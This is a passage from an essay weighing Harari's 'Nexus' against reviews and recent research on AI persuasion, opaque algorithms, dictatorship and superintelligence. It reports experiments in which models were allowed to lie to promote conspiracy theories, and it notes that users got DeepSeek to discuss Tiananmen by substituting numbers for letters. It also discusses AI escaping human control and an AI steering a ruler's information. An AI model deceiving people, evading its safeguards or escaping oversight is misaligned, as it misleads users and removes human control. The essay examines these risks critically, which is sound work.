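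The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation evidently doesn't change many people's views permanently, though daily conversations with a chatbot might still keep them persuaded.

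Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something close to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

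The results for open conversation therefore agree with the earlier experiment, and the disagreement is about what happens when people haven't been asked to listen. This is a serious problem for the idea that everyday chatbots will quietly steer their users' politics, but not a complete refutation. If users rarely mentioned the policy, the chatbot had few chances to bring it up, and an assistant that slips in remarks about economics is quite different from a companion that a lonely person has come to love. A one-point shift across a whole electorate could also decide a close election, if the shift were real and all the chatbots pushed the same way.

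Results outside the laboratory look more like those of the second experiment. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence, since many other things move voters and an advertisement is not a conversation. The reply rate is better evidence, because an AI can't overwhelm people with facts if they don't answer.

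Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Harari mainly fears manipulation. Evidence on manipulation comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which language models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Some models argued against the theory and others argued for it, with permission to lie. Both groups of models changed people's beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth.

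Harari says that truth tends to lose in a completely free fight, but truth and falsehood look about evenly matched here. When the model argued against conspiracy theories, it produced more of the large changes in belief and greatly improved the social media posts that participants drafted afterwards. Arguing for the theories had little effect on the posts. Corrections reversed the damage, and telling the model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This fits Harari's view that truth needs help from institutions, but the help took less effort than his history of science and the courts suggests.

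None of these experiments measured whether bots make people trust each other less. Harari's argument may be stronger on this point than his critics allow, because a bot can damage a conversation without convincing anybody. If people suspect that half the strangers who disagree with them online are programs, they have less reason to listen to any of them.

### Decisions that citizens cannot check

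Harari also worries about decisions that nobody can explain. He writes that "being unfathomable is deadly" for a democracy, because citizens can't correct what they don't understand, but that it helps a dictatorship. He adds that people who can no longer make sense of the system turn to conspiracy theories, or to a charismatic leader, because they can at least understand a human being.

One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison in 2013 after consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him high-risk. Loomis could not find out how it had reached this rating because the company treated its method as a trade secret, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. This is an injustice, or at least a gap in the procedure, but it has little to do with AI reasoning in ways people can't understand, because a legislature could require the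 company to publish its method. AlphaGo is the harder case, since its makers had full access to the program and still couldn't explain the move.

Tom Johnson thinks Harari has missed the self-correction that AI already has. Software companies release a product, listen to complaints and fix it in the next version. Johnson compares this cycle to the procedure for amending the US Constitution. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many users disliked its colder manner, and version 5.1 restored the warmth. He argues that AI can't be a complete black box, because then developers wouldn't know how to improve it. He sees Myanmar as an outlier from before the AI boom. He describes the norm as "much more boring", and his own examples are writing release notes faster and diagnosing the warning lights in his Volkswagen.

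Johnson describes a real mechanism, and Harari ought to have said more about it. But it mostly corrects faults that users notice and dislike. Making a chatbot warmer because users missed the warmth is somewhat like showing Facebook users more of what held their attention. Users may also prefer the faulty product, in which case a company that followed their feedback would make its model worse. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, people whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than did people whose chatbot had argued against one, and they came away trusting AI more.

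The people AI harms are often not its users, either. The Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers in this episode, and the Rohingya could hardly have protected themselves by rating their news feeds. Developers can improve a black-box model by testing its outputs, just as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, but they may still be unable to explain a particular decision to the person it affects. Users' complaints lead to a repair only if the company agrees to make one. Soviet geneticists were in a similar position, though they faced far worse penalties for complaining. Harari wants courts, journalists and researchers who don't need the company's permission, and Johnson proposes no replacement for them in the review.

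### What a dictator has to fear

AI helps dictators in some obvious ways. In communist Romania the state had an agent watch one worker every day for years, which no government could have done to everybody. Computers can follow millions of people at once, and Harari writes that they may "completely annihilate privacy". They also make it easier to process information in one place, which centralised states used to do badly.

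But Harari told GZERO Media that dictators "have problems too". One is that they rule by fear, and the secret police can't frighten a chatbot with prison or threats to its family. His example is Russia, where the constitution promises free speech but the state punishes people who use it. Russians learn to keep quiet about this contradiction, but a chatbot with access to the constitution and the news might point it out to anyone who asks.

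China's experience suggests that this is manageable. A regime can frighten the company that makes a chatbot, even if it can't frighten the chatbot itself. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and when the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, its chatbot declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put more than a hundred questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models, and found that the Chinese ones refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. Still, some users got DeepSeek to talk about the protests by asking it to replace certain letters with numbers. Harari seems right that a regime can't fully rely on a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects, but an occasional forbidden answer is a nuisance to a police state and probably doesn't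 threaten its survival.

Harari also warns that a dictator could lose power to an AI that controls the information he receives. The Roman emperor Tiberius left Rome for the island of Capri in his later years and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who controlled both access to him and much of his correspondence. Sejanus used this position to destroy rivals. Harari concludes that real power had moved to Sejanus because the information passed through him. If one AI system summarises the reports, identifies the traitors and drafts the options, a ruler who picks among those options decides very little. Democracies are less exposed because a program would have to capture the courts, parliament and press as well.

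But in 31 CE Tiberius had Sejanus arrested and executed. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius was saved by a warning that his sister-in-law Antonia sent through a trusted slave, a channel Sejanus did not control. Later dictators learned to keep several channels. Stalin had the party, the army and the secret police watch one another, and a modern ruler could buy AI systems from rival developers and compare their advice. This would help only if the systems made different mistakes, and systems trained on the same censored data might well make the same ones.

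## Reviews, proposals and Harari's warnings from 2024 to 2026

Reviewers found a good many mistakes in *Nexus* but disagreed about how much they matter. Harari wants institutions to reward people who find mistakes, and reviewers also disagreed about whether his proposals are too weak or hardly needed.

### The reviews

The trade press mostly liked the book. BookBrowse lists starred reviews from Kirkus and Booklist, although Publishers Weekly advised "a heaping dose of salt". The Economist's reviewer praised Harari's "strikingly original" idea that information links people whether or not it is true but warned, in extracts collected by The Week, that his leaps across millennia might give some readers whiplash. Michael Marshall of New Scientist liked the account of how institutions put together holy books, but thought the second half added nothing new to the debate about AI.

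In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), written for The Atlantic, the historian Daniel Immerwahr notes that Harari is popular with technology executives. Bill Gates blurbed *Sapiens* and Mark Zuckerberg promoted it. When Jeff Bezos testified to Congress by video in 2020, two of Harari's books stood on the nearly empty shelves behind him. Immerwahr compares Harari to an ideal chatbot because Harari "boils all of history down to bullet points". He also criticizes Harari for offering no specific solutions and not actively opposing AI development, according to the abstract of the print version, *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). Immerwahr would confront the AI companies with antitrust law and stricter regulation.

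James Ball's Spectator review, *Is now the most exciting point in human history?* (2024), mocks Harari's claim that information always connects. By that definition, Ball suggests, a string tying two pieces of glassware together would count as information. The objection is fair, because the definition is far too broad. But it matters less for Harari's history, which is mostly about documents, books and broadcasts, and these are information by any definition.

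The harshest review appeared in the New Zealand Listener (2024) under the headline *Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather*. Its reviewer places the book in a genre that the economist Michael Muthukrishna calls "The One Thing That Explains Everything", in this case shared stories. The reviewer also finds Harari's evolutionary explanation for why poets neglect bureaucracy very funny. Harari argues that people evolved to enjoy dramas about sex and rivalry, which is why the Hindu epic the *Ramayana* barely covers how its large kingdoms collect taxes.

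Other parts of the Listener review are weaker. The reviewer objects that people have held local assemblies throughout history, but Harari denies only that large-scale democracy was possible. The reviewer also complains that Harari never mentions language, although Harari credits new linguistic abilities with making shared stories possible. The reviewer's best point is that *Nexus* offers little more evidence than *Sapiens* did for the claim that changes in the brain caused a cognitive revolution. Experts had attacked *Sapiens* for asserting this without evidence.

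Robyn Arianrhod's review in Australian Book Review a month later was kinder, though she too thought many of the AI examples were already well known.

Reviewers in 2025 disagreed about whether Harari is an optimist. Manik Konch's *Review of "Nexus"* (2025), in the journal AI & Society, describes the book as "timely and incisive" and its author as "cautiously optimistic". The historian Niall Ferguson, in *The Doom Nexus* (2025), calls Harari "a prophet of doom for the Internet Age", accuses him of shallow scholarship, and attributes his sales to doom-mongering. Ferguson may be right about the sales, but a book that sells because it is frightening can still be correct. Konch's reading is closer to the text, since Harari predicts disaster only if institutions fail to correct themselves, and he thinks they still can.

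In the praise printed at the front of Harari's 2025 paperback, Gates admits that he used to see more information as always a good thing, and concedes that "he's right and I was wrong". This helps Harari because, as noted earlier, few people would defend the naive view if they saw it written down, yet at least one of the most influential people in computing held something close to it. Harari may not be the only reason Gates changed his mind. Fortune (2025) reported that Gates's daughter Phoebe was part of the reason he began to think differently about misinformation.

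### Objections to the book as a whole

The reviewer in Reason complains that Harari finds bad news and extrapolates from it, as though checks and balances would never emerge and nobody would take countermeasures. For example, Harari takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips exterminates humanity in the process. The reviewer replies that nobody gives a product a single goal and then releases it untested.

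Arianrhod reports that Harari answers complaints of this sort by saying that AI's creators have already done plenty to advertise its benefits. Gates made a related point in August 2026, when he accused the technology industry of knowingly playing down the dangers and said that addressing them should be "the world's top priority" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These points give Harari a good reason to write about problems, but they don't justify his forecasts. A forecast has to allow for the people who will try to prevent the disaster, and Harari, as a theorist of self-correction, should expect some people to try.

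He has a better answer in his epilogue, according to a chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's website. Harari reminds optimists who expect humanity to muddle through again, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, that the muddling included imperialism, mass slaughter and Nazism. Societies did eventually correct some of their mistakes, but only after enormous harm, and a civilisation with nuclear weapons and AI may not get a second attempt. So the disagreement is about how quickly corrections arrive. Facebook's slow response in Myanmar supports Harari, and the spam filter that caught the false murder tip in Philadelphia supports *Reason*, but neither case is much evidence about larger mistakes.

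Critics also object that Harari says too little about who owns AI and profits from it. Arianrhod notes that he describes a handful of under-regulated corporations without linking the problem to neo-liberalism, roughly the policy of leaving markets to run themselves. Ball adds that Facebook's managers chose to keep their recommendation engine and not to hire enough moderators. Harari blames Facebook's staff too, but calling the algorithm an agent draws attention away from them.

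His chapters on geopolitics partly answer this. He argues that information markets favour the largest company, because more users provide more data, which improves the algorithm and attracts still more users. He also warns of "data colonialism", in which poor countries supply the data, as colonies once supplied cotton, and then buy back the finished AI. Alternatively, he foresees a "Silicon Curtain", in which Chinese and American networks drift apart until people on each side live in separate worlds of information. These chapters mostly concern rivalry between countries. He explains why a few firms grow so large, but leaves open what a government should do about the ones on its own territory.

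In 2026 Harari became blunter about the technology companies. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview by the journalist Nicola Abé, introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology firms more than killer robots. In September the Spanish newspaper Hoy took its headline for another Abé interview (2026) from his remark that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to big technology companies. In November Microsoft published a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, as *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). A week later Kalaycı (2026), writing from the left, grouped both men ideologically with monopoly capital in *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*. Talking to an executive is weak evidence of agreeing with him, though Suleyman also supplied a blurb for *Nexus*.

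Arianrhod's third objection is that Harari leaves out technical progress in understanding AI and new proposals for guardrails. This is a serious objection because Harari thinks decisions nobody can explain are deadly for democracy, and much of his argument would fail if researchers could explain them. In May 2024, four months before the book appeared, researchers at Anthropic had found millions of recognisable concepts inside one of their language models. By amplifying one of these, the Golden Gate Bridge, they could make the model bring up the bridge in almost any conversation. This is still a long way from explaining why a program refused somebody a loan, so Harari could have discussed the research without giving up his conclusion.

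### What Harari proposes

Harari's clearest proposal is to ban bots that pose as people, though a bot could still join a discussion if it identified itself. He wrote about this in a September 2024 essay for the New York Times. According to Anthony Picciano's summary, Harari's greatest concern is AIs that pretend to be human. Harari borrows an analogy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money. Governments punish forgers because people would stop trusting money if anyone could print it, and Harari thinks conversation needs the same protection.

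He also wants to regulate the information market so that opaque algorithms built to hold people's attention don't alone determine what the public debates. He proposes new institutions that combine people and computers to check that algorithms are "safe and fair", in a phrase Arianrhod quotes. *Reason* notes that he wants social media platforms to do more to judge what is true, and objects that the platforms' past attempts went badly.

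Harari proposes four principles for personal data. Benevolence means that anyone who collects information about a person should use it mainly for that person's benefit, as a doctor does. Decentralisation means that no single institution should hold all personal data, so the police, for example, should not have everyone's medical records. Mutuality means that if governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must get more power to inspect them. The fourth principle is to leave room for change and rest. Algorithms should not fix people in a category for life, and people should be able to disconnect.

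*Reason* finds Harari's proposals "strangely muted" after hundreds of pages of apocalyptic warnings, and suggests he may secretly know that guesswork doesn't justify drastic action. Immerwahr also finds him short on specifics, but wants stronger measures. The data principles are more radical than either critic allows. Applied strictly, benevolence would end the business of selling people's attention to advertisers, which pays for most of Google and Facebook. The main weakness of the principles is enforcement. Harari describes how Iranian cameras spot women driving without headscarves and the system texts them a threat within seconds. A principle of benevolence won't help those women while their own government runs the cameras.

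The European Union had adopted something close to the ban on disguised bots before *Nexus* came out. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the chatbot rule. Since 2019, California has banned the use of undisclosed bots to deceive someone into buying something or to influence a vote. Since January 2026, it has also required a notice that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for human.

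Harari's main proposal was practical enough for legislators to adopt, which counts against the idea that he offers nothing specific. But it's easier to enforce against a company that sells a chatbot than against someone running thousands of fake accounts from abroad. It also does nothing about bots that are disclosed as AI. The people in Costello and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations still changed their beliefs about conspiracy theories.

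### The afterword of 2025

The paperback of *Nexus*, published on 16 September 2025 (Penguin, 2025), has a new afterword that Harari wrote that March. According to the summary on Doria's website, he emphasizes how far AI had already spread, with teenagers asking chatbots for relationship advice and military officers using AI to choose targets. He also describes Donald Trump's new administration as hostile to regulation and international cooperation, and argues that it was replacing human officials with software rather than abolishing bureaucracy.

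Harari's main fear in the afterword is AI bureaucrats, not the rebellious robots of Hollywood films. A program doesn't need to be as intelligent as a person to deny someone insurance or reject a job application, as long as an organisation acts on its output. This is the most convincing version of his warning because it requires no forecast about how clever AI will become; a judge was already consulting the COMPAS risk rating in 2013.

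The afterword ends with a paradox. People who run AI companies told Harari they had to hurry because they couldn't trust their rivals, yet they assumed they would be able to trust the superintelligent machines they were building. He concludes that people need to rebuild trust among themselves first, and that it isn't too late. But developers don't have to trust the machines to join the race. They may expect superintelligence to be dangerous and still hurry because they think somebody less careful will otherwise build it. Trust among rivals would help here too, but it takes a long time to build.

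### Warnings about losing control

Harari's public statements since then have increasingly been about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he argued that AI would take over whatever is made of words, including law and religion, and asked political leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons. In July he told Antonio Jiménez Barca of El País (2026) that an AI weapon could invent a weapon nobody had thought of.

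In August he discussed a forecast by Elon Musk with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. Musk had predicted that within ten years AI would far surpass human intelligence, create great abundance and probably escape human control. According to InternetUA (2026), Harari thought that AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping control were both quite likely on current trends, but not inevitable. He considers it irresponsible for people who run AI companies to call such outcomes inevitable. In InoSMI's Russian translation (2026) of the interview, he also teases Musk for expecting AI to take over in ten years while worrying about a civil war in Britain in twenty.

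His main example was finance. Few people understand the bond market even now. If AIs invent much more complicated instruments, he argues, people will understand them about as well as cows understand the shares and cheque books that control their lives. In the next crash, nobody could then explain to a president what went wrong or why the AI recommended a particular remedy. The example is good because it connects loss of control to self-correction: officials can't repair a system that none of them understands.

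Harari was less careful when he argued that trust is already moving from people to AI. He cited cryptocurrencies, whose users distrust bankers but trust algorithms, and called this money essentially AI-made. But Bitcoin's software follows fixed rules that people wrote and anyone can read, so by his own definition it is a tool, not an agent. He also cited people who distrust editors but get their news from social media feeds. But people scroll through plenty of things they don't trust, so reading a feed is poor evidence of trusting it.

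Harari gives only loose dates. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028, which InoSMI's introduction presents as a possible loss of control that year. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in London on 5 October how much time was left to act, he replied that nobody has any idea.

At the same event, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), Ressa asked whether AI development should stop or pause. Harari replied that this was "obviously not what we advocate", since AI could benefit medicine and transport. He wants people to use existing systems for such purposes and not to race to superintelligence, which he called "ideological, almost religious". This position is more definite than the one in the book, and it partly answers Immerwahr's complaint that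 he doesn't oppose AI development. Someone would still have to decide where useful AI ends and the race begins, and a company that improves a model for medical research may also be improving it for everything else.

Harari based his fear on the claim that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one. Chickens, he said, don't control humans. This argument fits poorly with his own books. In *Sapiens* he joked that wheat had domesticated humans, and in *Nexus* he insists that power comes from cooperation, not individual brilliance. He gives the example of nuclear physicists who take orders from theologians and party ideologues who couldn't build a bomb. He could reply that millions of AIs might also cooperate better than people do, and that an AI could tell stories better than the ideologues. That would be a stronger argument because it would use his own theory.

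His emphasis has therefore moved from the balance between truth and order towards loss of human control, though he had already warned in the 2024 prologue that AI might "escape our control and enslave or annihilate us". Noema titled an earlier interview about the book *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. Interviewers have also steered him towards the subject. Minton Beddoes asked about Musk's forecast, and Ressa asked whether anyone can control the models. In his answers about money and news, he still returns to trust between strangers, which concerned him in *Sapiens*.

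The change does affect what his proposals can achieve. Courts, journalists and rules about data are sensible protection against AI bureaucrats, whose decisions people can still overturn. If Harari is right that people can't control something more intelligent than themselves, the same measures would be of little use against a superintelligence, and they would have to take effect before anyone built one.
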